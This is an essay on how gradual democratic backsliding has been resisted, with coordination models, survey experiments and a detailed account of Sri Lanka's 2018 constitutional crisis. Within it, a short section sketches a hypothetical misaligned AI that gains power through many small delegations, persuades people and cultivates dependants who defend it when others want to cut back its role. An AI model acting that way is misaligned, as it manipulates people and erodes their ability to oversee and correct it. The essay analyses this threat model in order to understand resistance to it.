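# Gradual power grabs that were halted or reversed, and whether the same resistance would work against an AI

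## What counts as a gradual power grab, and as stopping one

Sometimes a president or ruling party wins a fair election and then, over several years, changes who appoints the judges, who may own a television station, who counts the votes and who may run for office. By the end the opposition still exists and may hold rallies, but it has little chance of winning. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, democratic erosion or autocratization. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries where democracy was in decline at the end of 2025, with 41% of the world's population. The count also includes countries without elected leaders, such as Burkina Faso and Niger, which are under military rule. Opponents have stopped or reversed backsliding by elected governments in a few countries, including Sri Lanka in 2018, Poland in 2023, Israel in 2023 and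 Brazil from 2022 on.

A *gradual power grab* is a series of steps, most of them lawful in form, by which officeholders weaken the bodies and rules that could check or remove them. The nearest term in the literature is "executive aggrandizement", which *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses for elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power one at a time, through referendums, new constitutions, or courts and parliaments that their supporters control. Because elected officials vote for or decree each change, the leader can present it as the will of the people. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of the paper's main examples. His party's government passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the council that oversees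 judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

A coup differs from a gradual power grab in pace, legality and who carries it out. Bermeo defines a coup as an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. It usually takes days and openly breaks the law, and the people behind it tend to rely on armed force instead of the electoral support Erdoğan had. These differences often go together, but they don't have to, and how gradual a power grab is is a matter of degree. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. A grab that goes through parliament can also be fast. El Salvador's democracy score fell so steeply between 2019 and 2021, under the elected president Nayib Bukele, that Nord and colleagues find almost no comparable declines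 except in military coups.

### Why gradual grabs should be harder to resist

Gradual power grabs are usually thought to meet weaker resistance than coups, mainly because no single step seems worth resisting. Bermeo expects "only fragmented resistance" to piecemeal change, and she adds several practical reasons. New district boundaries or voter-registration rules are too technical to draw large protests. Court-packing is easier to explain as a danger, but the people likely to object are jurists and journalists, whom a government can dismiss as special interests or tools of a discredited old order. It can call civic groups tools of foreign powers, an accusation that is more believable when they do receive money from abroad. Leaders also tend to attempt gradual power grabs where a majority already supports them and the opposition is already divided.

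That last reason complicates the rest. If leaders take the gradual route mostly where their opponents are already weak, resistance may be feeble mainly because of that weakness, not because the grab is gradual. Bermeo argues from examples and doesn't measure resistance, so she can't separate the two explanations. Four cases can't settle this either, but they can show whether strong resistance to a gradual grab is possible, and what it needed.

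People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as a power grab. Established democracies routinely change their election and media laws, and the institutions a government targets are not always very democratic themselves. In Ecuador, hostile media, street protests and decisions by legislators and judges had cut short the terms of all three of Rafael Correa's elected predecessors. Bermeo thinks Correa was reacting predictably to that history when he moved against the same institutions. The governments of Poland, Israel and other countries also had arguments for their changes, and whether a given step was a reform or a power grab has to be argued case by case.

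A *coup-like trigger* is a sudden, public and plainly unlawful seizure of power. It shows everyone at once that somebody has broken the rules, which a bill on judicial appointments mostly doesn't do. This creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the rules were broken, knows that the others know it, and so on. A *rallying event* is any public event, lawful or not, after which opponents expect one another to act. Coup-like triggers are one kind, and an election date or the sacking of a minister could be another. The distinction matters because the four cases are poor evidence against the usual view if they turn out to have had coup-like triggers.

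### Three kinds of check

*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) sorts the constraints on a government by who applies them. Other state institutions, chiefly courts and parliament, provide *horizontal* accountability. For example, a court can strike down a decree, and a parliamentary committee can demand documents. Voters provide *vertical* accountability. The press and civil society (unions, charities, protest movements) provide *diagonal* accountability. They can't usually remove anyone from office themselves, but they can expose what a government is doing and push voters, judges and legislators to act.

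Governments seem to wear these checks down in a rough order. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) covers all 69 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, and compares 31 indicators in pairs to find which tended to fall first. Horizontal checks tended to fall first, then diagonal ones, then vertical ones. Voters may therefore still be able to remove a government after the courts have weakened.

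This order is only a general tendency, and the first two places in it seem less certain than the third. Sato and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of eight severe cases, in which governments typically attacked the media, universities and civil society before formal institutions like elections. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship is the most common tactic among the 44 countries now in decline (32 countries), followed by repression of civil society (30). The order differed little between democracies that broke down and those that survived, except that democracy typically broke down where a government began by weakening oversight of the executive, parliament's capacity to investigate, or the independence of the election authority.

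The checks may work best together. Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, studied three countries where erosion went far but stopped before democracy broke down: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). They conclude that erosion stopped when civil society put pressure on the leader at the same time as voters, parties, judges or legislators did. Term limits or independent courts helped, as did economic downturns and public anger over corruption. The finding is plausible, but Laebens and Lührmann chose these cases because erosion stopped, so the study can't show how often the same combination fails.

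Some resistance fits none of these categories well. One example is *withdrawal of cooperation*, when people whose work or obedience a power-holder needs, such as soldiers, officials or workers, refuse to give it. A general who ignores an order isn't holding the president to account in the ordinary sense, but his refusal may matter more in a crisis than a court ruling.

### How a decline becomes an "episode"

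Much of the research compares countries using scores from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, of the media and of association. Courts and parliament are covered mainly by a second measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the electoral score with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive.

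An *autocratization episode* is a period of sustained decline in the electoral score. Under the default settings in V-Dem's codebook, a possible episode opens when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches about 0.1. Researchers treat smaller total falls as fluctuation, which might be only rating error. When an episode counts, they date it back to the year the decline began. A country that lost 0.015 a year would stay off the list for six years and appear on it in the seventh.

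Cambodia, for example, joined the list only with the 2025 data, although its episode began in 2015, because each year's change had been marginal. The high threshold is reasonable because it is meant to prevent false alarms. But it can leave a slow decline undetected for a decade, even with scores from thousands of specialists, who have more information than ordinary citizens do.

V-Dem defines a *U-turn* as a decline followed within five years by a recovery large enough to count as an episode itself. Of the four cases, only Poland and Brazil qualify. The data show Sri Lanka as simply becoming more democratic from about 2020. Nord and colleagues credit the protests that drove out President Gotabaya Rajapaksa in 2022 and do not mention 2018. Israel lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2023, but it is neither among the 44 countries in decline nor among the eleven that had just left that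 list.

Part of the explanation is probably that a law weakening a supreme court lowers the liberal score directly, but lowers the electoral score only if elections, speech or association also suffer. The other part is that if opponents stop a power grab early, the score may never fall by 0.1, and then there is no episode to count as reversed. Statistics that require a fall of 0.1 will therefore tend to leave out the quickest successes.

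### Blocked, voted out, restored

Resistance can "work" in different senses. Opponents may block a measure, for example when a bill fails or a court annuls a decree, but the government stays in office and can try again. Voters may remove the leader, but the leader's judges and laws remain. Restoring the institutions is a separate step that can take years, and neither a blocked measure nor a lost election guarantees it.

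Opponents *halt* a power grab when they stop further steps, even if earlier ones stand. They *reverse* it when they undo steps already taken, or when those who took them lose office. A power grab can therefore count as reversed well before the country's institutions have recovered. In Poland, for example, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. The country's liberal score has since made the second-largest recovery of the ten U-turns under way, but Nord and colleagues still place it below its 2015 level.

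Success may also be temporary. Benin, one of the three countries where Laebens and Lührmann found that erosion had stopped, elected Patrice Talon in 2016, and its democracy had broken down by 2019. Bermeo, writing at the end of 2015, was encouraged by Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. Ten years later, V-Dem classifies Venezuela as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. Some declines end only because the leaders have got what they wanted, as in Russia and Türkiye. Estimates of how often erosion is reversed therefore depend heavily on which of these outcomes researchers count.

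The four cases came out differently:

| Country | Years | What the leader or government attempted | Who stopped it | Halted or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 2018 | The president dismissed the prime minister, appointed a rival and tried to dissolve parliament | The Supreme Court and a majority in parliament | Reversed; the prime minister returned, and the president kept his own office |
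| Poland | 2015–2023 | The Law and Justice party extended its control over the courts and public media | Voters, who gave a group of opposition parties a majority | Reversed by loss of office; restoration incomplete |
| Israel | 2023 | The governing coalition sought to limit the Supreme Court's powers and gain more say over the choice of judges | Protesters, strikers, reservists who refused to serve, and later the Supreme Court | Mostly halted; the government stayed in office |
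| Brazil | 2022 on | President Jair Bolsonaro attacked the courts and the voting system, then tried to keep power after losing an election | Voters, judges, politicians, and generals who declined to go along | Reversed; he lost office, and a court later convicted him of an attempted coup |

Sri Lanka and Brazil are the least gradual cases. The Sri Lankan crisis lasted weeks, and the Brazilian one ended in something close to an ordinary coup attempt.

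### An AI in the government's place

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. In the hypothetical case that resembles a gradual power grab in its pace and legal form, the AI never attacks anyone. Companies and ministries give it more and more work because it does the work well, perhaps starting with drafting and scheduling and ending with decisions that nobody has time to check. It gradually persuades the people it deals with, and some who come to owe their income or standing to it defend it when others want to cut back its role. Each step is lawful, or looks lawful, and most are sensible choices by the people who make them. The AI has no weapons, and because it holds no office, it has no term that runs out and no election to lose. Its influence rests on the many people who have each delegated something to it. To end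 that influence, those people, their employers or a legislature would have to take the work back.

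## How opponents come to act together when no single step is shocking

Opposing a government alone is usually pointless and sometimes dangerous. A judge who refuses to apply a new law may lose her post, but if most of her colleagues refuse too, the government may have to back down. Each opponent's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do, which economists call a coordination problem.

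Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this idea to citizens who police the state. He argues that officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, which mostly means when they expect citizens to react together. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts from a society of one sovereign and two citizens, A and B. The sovereign falls if both citizens resist but survives if only one does, so he can take from A and either leave B alone or give B a share. B has little reason to accept the burdens of resisting, and A, who knows this, gives in. Both would be safer if they always defended each other, but whoever isn't the current victim is tempted to stand aside. Weingast thinks citizens can't easily resolve such asymmetries without some central coordination.

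A constitution can help opponents coordinate by settling in advance which acts deserve a joint reaction. If it limits presidents to two terms, everyone can see when a president breaks the limit, and can expect others to have noticed. People who take power gradually mostly avoid crossing such clear lines. A new way of appointing judges may be constitutional, and people who dislike it can disagree about whether it is the step to resist.

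In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) draw on sixteen cases to identify three causes of backsliding, one of which is that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". Division alone can be enough to keep opponents from stopping a government. Suppose a government has 100 opponents, and 40 of them must act at the same time to stop it. If it takes ten steps that each outrage a different ten opponents, all 100 protest at some point, but never more than ten at once, and the government completes all ten steps.

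### One step, and ten steps seen as one

Now suppose that all 100 dislike every step equally. Each person who acts loses 2 if enough others join (a day's pay, perhaps) and 10 if they don't, because the government can punish a few people much more easily than a crowd. One step harms each opponent by 1, and ten steps by 10. Each opponent believes that enough others will join with probability *p*. The example ignores free-riding by counting the harm averted as a gain from taking part. In reality, people who stay at home also benefit if the others succeed.

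Against a single step, the expected gain from acting is

*p*(1 − 2) − 10(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 10.

This is negative at any probability. Even someone who is certain that the others will join loses 1 by joining them, so nobody acts. Against ten steps seen as one, the expected gain is

*p*(10 − 2) − 10(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 10,

which is positive once *p* exceeds about 0.56. More generally, if success averts a harm of *h*, people act when *p* is greater than 10/(*h* + 8).

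| Steps that opponents see as one | Harm averted | How likely it must be that enough others join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No probability is high enough |
| 2 | 2 | Certainty only breaks even |
| 3 | 3 | Above 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 | Above 0.77 |
| 10 | 10 | Above 0.56 |

These numbers are invented, and different ones would give different thresholds. But whenever resisting would harm people more than any single step, those who judge each step separately will sensibly let them all pass, and end up much worse off than if they had resisted. Luo and Przeworski (2023) start from the same puzzle in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, asking how small steps can lead to catastrophe when the people they hurt don't react in time.

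Opponents who see the ten steps as one plan must also expect enough others to act. If everyone expects the others to act, each gains 8 by acting, and if everyone expects the others to stay at home, each does better to stay at home, so either expectation comes true. *p* therefore depends on what people believe about one another's beliefs. Suppose all 100 opponents privately see the steps as one plan, but each thinks that only 30 people do. Each then expects at most 30 to turn out, ten too few, and stays at home. Common knowledge matters because opponents need to know that the others have understood too.

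A sudden event like a coup does great harm, and that harm becomes common knowledge the same day. Opponents of a gradual power grab need both the harm and the common knowledge to come about in some other way, and the two may come at different times.

### How people come to see one plan

Sometimes a government groups the steps itself, by announcing several measures at once. Someone who would shrug at a new rule for choosing judges may react to a list that also takes away the court's power to strike down laws. Experience abroad can have the same effect. In Turkey, the 2014 law that gave the justice minister power over the judges' council was one step in a longer series, and people elsewhere who knew this had a reason to treat a similar bill as more than an administrative matter. (An AI that gained influence through many separate delegations might never announce a package, and there might be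 no earlier case to compare it with.)

The inference can be wrong, though, because plenty of governments change how they appoint judges and stop there. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg in which voters can't tell whether their leader is an "ideologue," who wants wider powers only to carry out his policies, or a "closet autocrat," who also wants the power for its own sake. Voters keep supporting the leader as long as his reform stays below a certain size. They allow a larger reform if they think closet autocrats are rare or if they want big policy changes themselves.

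In one equilibrium of the model, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters can't tell from the proposal which kind they face. Voters can tell them apart by enforcing a stricter limit, but then an honest reformer can't give them the policy they wanted. So voters who let an early step pass may be making a reasonable bet that goes wrong, and aren't necessarily careless or indifferent to democracy.

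Waiting for better evidence can also make resistance less worthwhile. In a model by Howell and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues also review, a legislature that blocks a leader's latest demand doesn't take back the powers he gained earlier. Suppose that in the worked example, eight of the ten steps are already law and opponents can't undo them. Success now averts a harm of only 2, so resisting leaves opponents no better off than doing nothing, even if they are certain that others will join. The leader may also have used the earlier steps to make resistance more dangerous. If the loss from failure is 20 instead of 10, opponents need *p* above 0.71 even when they can still avert the full harm. Recognizing the plan late may therefore be of little use unless opponents can reverse the earlier steps as well as halt the next one.

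### Events that change what people expect of one another

Opponents may also underestimate their own numbers. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. In an abstract that Appel (2011) quotes in *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere*, Kuran argues that a government which looks unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size, even if an insignificant event caused the rise.

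Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page about Kuran's theory, explains this with thresholds. A person's threshold is the smallest number of visible dissidents that would lead her to show that she is one too. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. If one of the people waiting for two becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, she joins. There are then two protesters, so the other person who was waiting for two joins as well, and so on until all ten are protesting. An outsider who counted protesters the day before would have seen only one and would not have expected others to join.

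People may switch sides quickly partly because they never liked pretending. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that hiding one's views is a burden.

Kuran's account probably fits an elected government only in part during its early years. People can still mostly say what they think, and pollsters can ask them, so opponents know roughly how many they are, but not how many would strike, resign or march. The account should fit better later, if officials and journalists have come to fear for their jobs. It is also much easier to apply after the fact, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and most small events may not start a cascade.

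A rallying event works mainly by raising *p*. When opponents see ten steps as one, a rise in *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 turns an expected loss of 4.6 into an expected gain of 2.6. When they see only a single step, acting has an expected loss however high *p* rises. Rallying events should therefore work best where opponents already see a larger threat, or where the event makes them see one.

Elections have some advantages over protests here. Opponents know the date well ahead, as Poles did in 2023, and act on roughly the same day. Because the ballot is secret, they also risk little if they lose. If the burden of voting is 0.5 whatever the result, and free-riding is again set aside, it is worth voting against even a single step once *p* passes 0.5. But the election may come years after the steps that matter, and voters have to judge those steps together with taxes, pensions and everything else the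 government has done.

A court ruling can come sooner. When judges declare a measure unlawful, people who can't follow the legal detail get a signal that everyone else can see too, and officials get a lawful reason to refuse an order. This helps less if the leader has already chosen the judges or persuaded his supporters that they are partisan. Dismissing an official can also bring people out to protest, even when it is within the leader's powers, because they all hear of it within hours and can understand it without reading a bill. This happened when Israel's prime minister dismissed his defence minister in 2023.

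Opposition parties can try to create a rallying event by calling people onto the streets, but only if people believe them. Miller modelled this problem in 2021, in work that Grillo and colleagues review. In the model, voters can't see whether the leader has tried to subvert democracy. The opposition has imperfect evidence and can ask voters to mobilize, but it takes office if they succeed, so it has a motive to raise false alarms. Voters who are very ready to defend democracy can therefore make it less stable, because the opposition raises more false alarms and a leader who expects protests whatever he does has less to lose from a real power grab. A fixed election date doesn't have this problem, and a court has less of it as long as people think the judges have nothing to gain.

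### Do people punish breaches that arrive one at a time?

Unlike the opponents in the worked example, who ignore every small step, real people may react to some of them. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested this in January 2024 on 4,234 American adults. They read about a hypothetical state governor who shared their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana, and who belonged to their party if they had one. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor early in a recall election.

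About a quarter of the respondents saw six actions that were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget. The rest saw six breaches of democratic principles in one of three orders: mildest first, most severe first, or mixed. The mildest breach was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help run elections. The most severe was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control over elections. Yeung based the ranking on an earlier survey of 1,568 people. Their average ratings of harm ranged only from 50 to 68 out of 100, so none of the breaches was anything like a coup.

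When the governor began with the mildest breach, 30% of respondents chose recall immediately, and 46% had done so after two breaches. When the governor began with the most severe, 52% chose recall immediately, and a third of the rest did so after the next breach. In any given period of the six, respondents who saw the most severe breaches first were 32% more likely to turn against the governor than those who saw the mildest first. A mixed order protected the governor about as well as a rising one. In all three orders, though, 18 to 19% of respondents never chose recall.

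Starting small therefore delayed the backlash in the experiment but didn't make it smaller. The delay didn't harm voters, because they always had another recall vote and the governor couldn't interfere with it. A real leader can use the delay to take over the election commission.

The results also count somewhat against a theory by Grillo and Prato, in which a leader shocks voters first, then partly backs down and gains from their relief. Yeung's governors did worst when they began with the most severe breach, perhaps because so many respondents had turned against them before they could feel any relief. But Yeung didn't design the experiment to test that theory.

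These findings are more hopeful than those of earlier experiments, in which people chose between two candidates. Graham and Svolik reported in 2020 that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first in such choices. Yeung's respondents didn't have to vote for the other party to punish their own, which probably explains some of the difference.

About four in five respondents whose governor eroded democracy chose recall at least once, but so did 60% of those whose governor did nothing undemocratic. The breaches therefore account for only about 21 percentage points, and the result doesn't show that four in five voters would turn against a real leader who eroded democracy. Respondents risked nothing by choosing recall, and the governor was imaginary and offered no justification, whereas real leaders have loyal followers and usually a case to make. Experiments on democratic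 backsliding generally share this weakness, so *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality*, a two-wave survey in six countries including Poland and Brazil, compares support for real breaches with support for hypothetical ones.

Each respondent also answered alone, and nothing depended on how many others agreed. Yeung measured whether people come to object to a series of steps, which corresponds to the harm in the worked example. To learn about *p*, an experimenter would have to make the penalty for acting depend on how many other respondents acted.

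### What the arithmetic leaves out

Free-riding is the most obvious omission. If 40 other people stop the government, someone who stayed at home avoids the harm of 10 without the burden of protesting, while those who took part gain only 8 overall. Her decision changes the outcome only if exactly 39 others act. If people weighed only these gains and losses, almost nobody would protest. Many people do, so they must have other reasons, such as duty, anger or not wanting to let their friends down. Unions and other organizations can strengthen these motives, because their members know who turned up.

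The example also assumes that the 100 opponents' only political goal is to stop the ten steps. Real voters may dislike the steps and still prefer the government to its rivals. Someone who would lose 10 from the steps but 6 from an opposition victory has only 4 to gain, and needs *p* above 0.83. In Svolik's 2020 model, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, voters with extreme policy views make the same trade-off. They tolerate electoral manipulation by a leader on their side, and the more such voters there are, the more a leader can manipulate elections. In Yeung's experiment, hostility towards the other party made less difference than this might suggest. A one-standard-deviation rise in hostility was associated with an increase of only two to five percentage points in the chance of never choosing recall.

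Luo and Przeworski's own answer to their puzzle relies on this kind of trade-off and doesn't require stealth. Citizens in their model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when someone better comes along. Each time the leader tilts the rules, he becomes harder to remove, and citizens take this into account. If they like him much more than his likely rivals, they knowingly let him do it, because they don't expect to want a replacement. If they dislike him so much that they would vote him out whoever stood against him, he can stay in office only by tilting the rules, so he does. In the working-paper version, Luo and Przeworski (2019) call the first case "populism" and the second "polarization". In the model, democracy is safe from backsliding only when citizens find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

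If this is right, showing people that the steps form one plan won't be enough where most of them prefer the leader anyway. They would also need an alternative they could tolerate.

Some citizens welcome the steps themselves, perhaps because they think that unelected judges have too much power or that the state broadcaster has always favoured the other side. An event that rallies opponents may bring out these supporters too. The number of people who must act is then no longer fixed at 40, and it probably rises with the number willing to defend the government.

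## How Sri Lanka's court and parliament undid a change of prime minister in 2018

Sri Lanka's voters elect the president directly, while the prime minister needs a majority in parliament. On 26 October 2018 President Maithripala Sirisena dismissed Prime Minister Ranil Wickremesinghe and gave the job to Mahinda Rajapaksa, a former president whom Sirisena had beaten in the 2015 election. Wickremesinghe was back in office seven weeks later, and Sirisena was still president.

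Rajapaksa's presidency, from 2005 to 2015, fits the definition of a gradual power grab better than the events of 2018 do. *Constitutional Chaos in Sri Lanka* (Neo, 2018) describes how the 18th Amendment of 2010 abolished the two-term limit and let the president choose senior judges and the heads of independent commissions without the approval of a Constitutional Council. In January 2013, after the Supreme Court had ruled against the government several times, parliament impeached the chief justice and Rajapaksa removed her. He lost the next election to Sirisena, one of his former ministers, who had promised 100 days of constitutional reform. The main result was the 19th Amendment of 2015. Welikala (2015), in *Sri Lanka*, describes its drafting as chaotic and sometimes fractious. Its loose wording became important in 2018.

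### What the 19th Amendment took from the president

The Sri Lankan parliament's *Nineteenth Amendment to the Constitution* (2015) restored the two-term presidential limit and the Constitutional Council, a ten-member body that includes the prime minister, the Speaker and the leader of the opposition. The president could no longer appoint a Supreme Court judge without the Council's approval.

The amendment also narrowed the president's legal immunity. It let anyone ask the Supreme Court to review his official acts by naming the attorney general as the respondent, though nobody could sue him personally while he held office. In an Associated Press report carried by The Diplomat, M.A. Sumanthiran, an MP who argued for the petitioners in 2018, credited this change with making the case possible.

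Before 2015 a president could dissolve parliament one year into its term. From 2015 he had to wait until four and a half years into the five-year term, unless two-thirds of all MPs asked him to do it sooner. On Neo's reading, he also lost the right to dismiss the prime minister. Prime ministers left office only if they resigned, if they ceased to be MPs, or if parliament voted no confidence or rejected the government's budget or policy statement. *Parliament and Government after the Nineteenth Amendment* explains that the president needed the prime minister's advice to remove any other minister.

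### Seven weeks

Sirisena and Wickremesinghe governed in a coalition of two parties that had been rivals for six decades, and they quarrelled. Sirisena complained that Wickremesinghe took decisions alone and belonged to a privileged class that didn't understand ordinary people. A scandal over central bank bonds implicated Wickremesinghe and his associates, and Sirisena accused him of failing to investigate a plot to assassinate the president. These complaints were serious, but Sirisena may also have seen an alliance with Rajapaksa as his best chance of a second term. S.D. Muni, a former Indian envoy writing in The Wire, points out that Rajapaksa's new party had won the local elections of February 2018 by a wide margin.

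Hours before the dismissal, Sirisena's party alliance left the coalition. According to *The Courts Respond to Executive Tyranny in Sri Lanka* (Gomez, 2019), he argued that the cabinet had therefore ceased to exist and that he was free to appoint a new prime minister. Wickremesinghe refused to leave his official residence. The next day Sirisena suspended parliament until 14 November, which gave Rajapaksa time to look for a majority. He didn't find one, and on 9 November Sirisena dissolved parliament and called an election for 5 January.

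Opponents filed petitions against the dissolution on Monday 12 November, the next working day. On Tuesday the Supreme Court suspended the dissolution until 7 December and ordered the Election Commission to stop preparing for the election. Parliament met on Wednesday and passed a motion of no confidence in Rajapaksa, then passed another on 16 November. His supporters tried to prevent a vote by occupying the Speaker's chair and throwing books and water mixed with chilli powder. Rajapaksa's side called the votes invalid, and he carried on as prime minister.

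After 122 MPs brought a case against Rajapaksa and his ministers, the Court of Appeal ordered them on 3 December to stop carrying out their duties until it had decided whether they held office lawfully. On 12 December, 117 MPs voted for Wickremesinghe as prime minister. The next day, seven Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously that the dissolution of parliament was unconstitutional. Rajapaksa resigned on 15 December, and Wickremesinghe took the oath on the 16th.

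### How the judges answered the president's lawyers

Sirisena dissolved parliament three years, two months and eight days after it first met on 1 September 2015, and MPs hadn't asked him to. Article 70 of the constitution seemed to forbid this, because it bars the president from dissolving parliament in its first four and a half years unless MPs request it.

The attorney general therefore relied on Article 33(2)(c), which came from the same 2015 amendment. It lists powers that the president has "in addition to" his others, including the power to dissolve parliament. It sets no time limit and doesn't refer to Article 70. He argued that there were now two routes to a dissolution, one that parliament started and one that the president could use whenever he liked. Other lawyers on the president's side cited Article 62, under which a parliament lasts five years unless it is "sooner dissolved".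 They thought the Sinhala text gave him a wider power than the English.

They also argued that someone had to be able to end the deadlock if nobody could form a government. By their count, only two of the seven parliamentary elections from 1989 to 2015 had given one party or alliance a clear majority. They said an early election would promote people's right to vote rather than violate it.

The Supreme Court of Sri Lanka (2018) rejected all of this. Article 33 grants the president the power to dissolve parliament, but only Article 70 explains how he may use it, so the judges read the two together and held that the detailed rule limited the general one. On the attorney general's reading, Article 70 would have had no effect. A president could have dissolved a parliament that was about to impeach him, or a newly elected one because he disliked the result. The judges saw no appreciable difference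 between the two language versions. They also held that an unlawfully called election wouldn't be a true exercise of the right to vote, and that MPs could ask for a lawful one by a two-thirds vote. One of the seven judges, Sisira de Abrew, agreed with the result but gave separate reasons (Sooriyagoda, 2018).

Wijeyesekera (2024), in *Sampanthan v Attorney General*, thinks the judges were right but made the case look easier than it was, because the loosely worded clauses left some room for the president's reading. She wishes they had relied more on the purposes of the fixed term, which included stopping presidents from obstructing parliament and from choosing a convenient election date. If she is right about the wording, judges friendlier to the president could have found a respectable argument for ruling in his favour.

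The Supreme Court also did not decide whether Wickremesinghe's dismissal was lawful. Three of the ten petitions challenged it, but the court held that the case concerned only the dissolution of parliament. The Court of Appeal's order was temporary, and Rajapaksa resigned before a final judgment. His opponents therefore reversed the dismissal without a final ruling that it was unlawful. The judges had kept parliament in existence, and Rajapaksa didn't have the votes he needed there.

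### Why Rajapaksa never reached 113

Parliament has 225 seats, so a majority is 113. Wickremesinghe's United National Party (UNP) had 106. Singh (2018) in *Sri Lanka* counts 95 for Sirisena and Rajapaksa at the start, while Muni counts 97 and says they never had more than 105. The Tamil National Alliance (TNA), the main party of the Tamil minority, had 16 seats, and the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna (JVP), a Marxist party, had six.

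By Muni's figures, the TNA's 16 votes would have given Rajapaksa exactly the 113 he needed. Without them he needed 16 defectors, and he found eight. Attanayake and Kapur (2018), in *The End of Sri Lanka's Political Crisis*, mention allegations that MPs were offered bribes and ministerial posts, and say that some MPs changed sides so often that it was hard to keep count. Rajapaksa's peak of 105 and the 122 MPs who went to the Court of Appeal add up to 227, two more than there are seats, which fits the reports of MPs changing sides.

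The Tamil National Alliance (TNA) had strong reasons to refuse Rajapaksa. His government had killed thousands of Tamil civilians while winning the civil war in 2009, and Western governments were still pressing Sri Lanka to hold somebody responsible. But the TNA wasn't part of Wickremesinghe's government, which had done little to pursue this. The TNA's leader, Rajavarothiam Sampanthan, was the leader of the opposition, and he brought the lead case against the dissolution of parliament. In his petition, he conceded that an election might suit his party but insisted that it had to be lawful.

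The JVP's leader, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, was another of the petitioners, but he said that Sirisena, Rajapaksa and Wickremesinghe had all lost the moral right to represent the people. The JVP wanted to abolish the executive presidency and introduced a motion to do so two days after Wickremesinghe's return.

The two parties only had to agree that parliament chooses the prime minister and that a president can't dissolve it for choosing someone he dislikes. They didn't have to like the man they were helping. Everyone also knew that a majority took 113 MPs, and 122 MPs could show they had one by putting their names to a court case. In the earlier example of 100 opponents, by contrast, nobody could be sure that 40 would act.

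### The Speaker, officials, protesters and creditors

The Speaker, Karu Jayasuriya, kept parliament working. With his chair occupied and MPs fighting around him, he took the vote by voice and announced that there was no longer a prime minister or a cabinet. He belonged to the UNP, so he was not neutral, and Rajapaksa's side accused him of breaking procedure. But his announcement mattered because the 122 MPs based their Court of Appeal case on the two no-confidence votes. MPs also voted to cut off the budgets of Rajapaksa and his ministers.

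Much of the pressure on Sirisena was probably financial. Attanayake and Kapur explain that parliament hadn't passed a budget for 2019 and that a foreign debt of US$1 billion fell due in January. The constitution lets a president spend without a budget for a limited period, but only if he has dissolved parliament. Once the court had suspended the dissolution, Sirisena needed a parliamentary majority to pay for anything after New Year, and the majority was against him. Foreign lenders added to the pressure through the January deadline, but it is less clear that foreign governments did. India issued a cautious statement about respect for democratic values, but the praise from Washington, London and the United Nations that Singh quotes came after Wickremesinghe had returned.

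Thousands of people marched against the dismissal in the first month, according to Neo. Civil society groups and trade unions held a continuous protest in a Colombo park from 21 November to 14 December. The court had suspended the dissolution and parliament had voted twice before this protest began, so it can't explain those decisions. The protest may have made it harder for MPs to change sides in the weeks that followed, though that is difficult to show.

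One official, Ratnajeevan Hoole, did resist openly. A member of the three-person Election Commission, he asked the Supreme Court to strike down the election that he would have had to run. According to Colombo Telegraph's *Lawyers Slam President's Illegal Dissolution At SC*, he told the judges that the dissolution was illegal on its face and that he was duty bound to see that people honoured the constitution. He seems to have been an exception. The attorney general and the president's secretary defended the dissolution, and Gomez, Singh, and Attanayake and Kapur describe no wider refusal by civil servants.

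They don't describe the army taking sides either. Sirisena was its commander-in-chief, and if soldiers had cleared the prime minister's residence or closed parliament, the court's orders might have had little effect. It is hard to tell whether he was unwilling to use the soldiers or doubted that they would obey.

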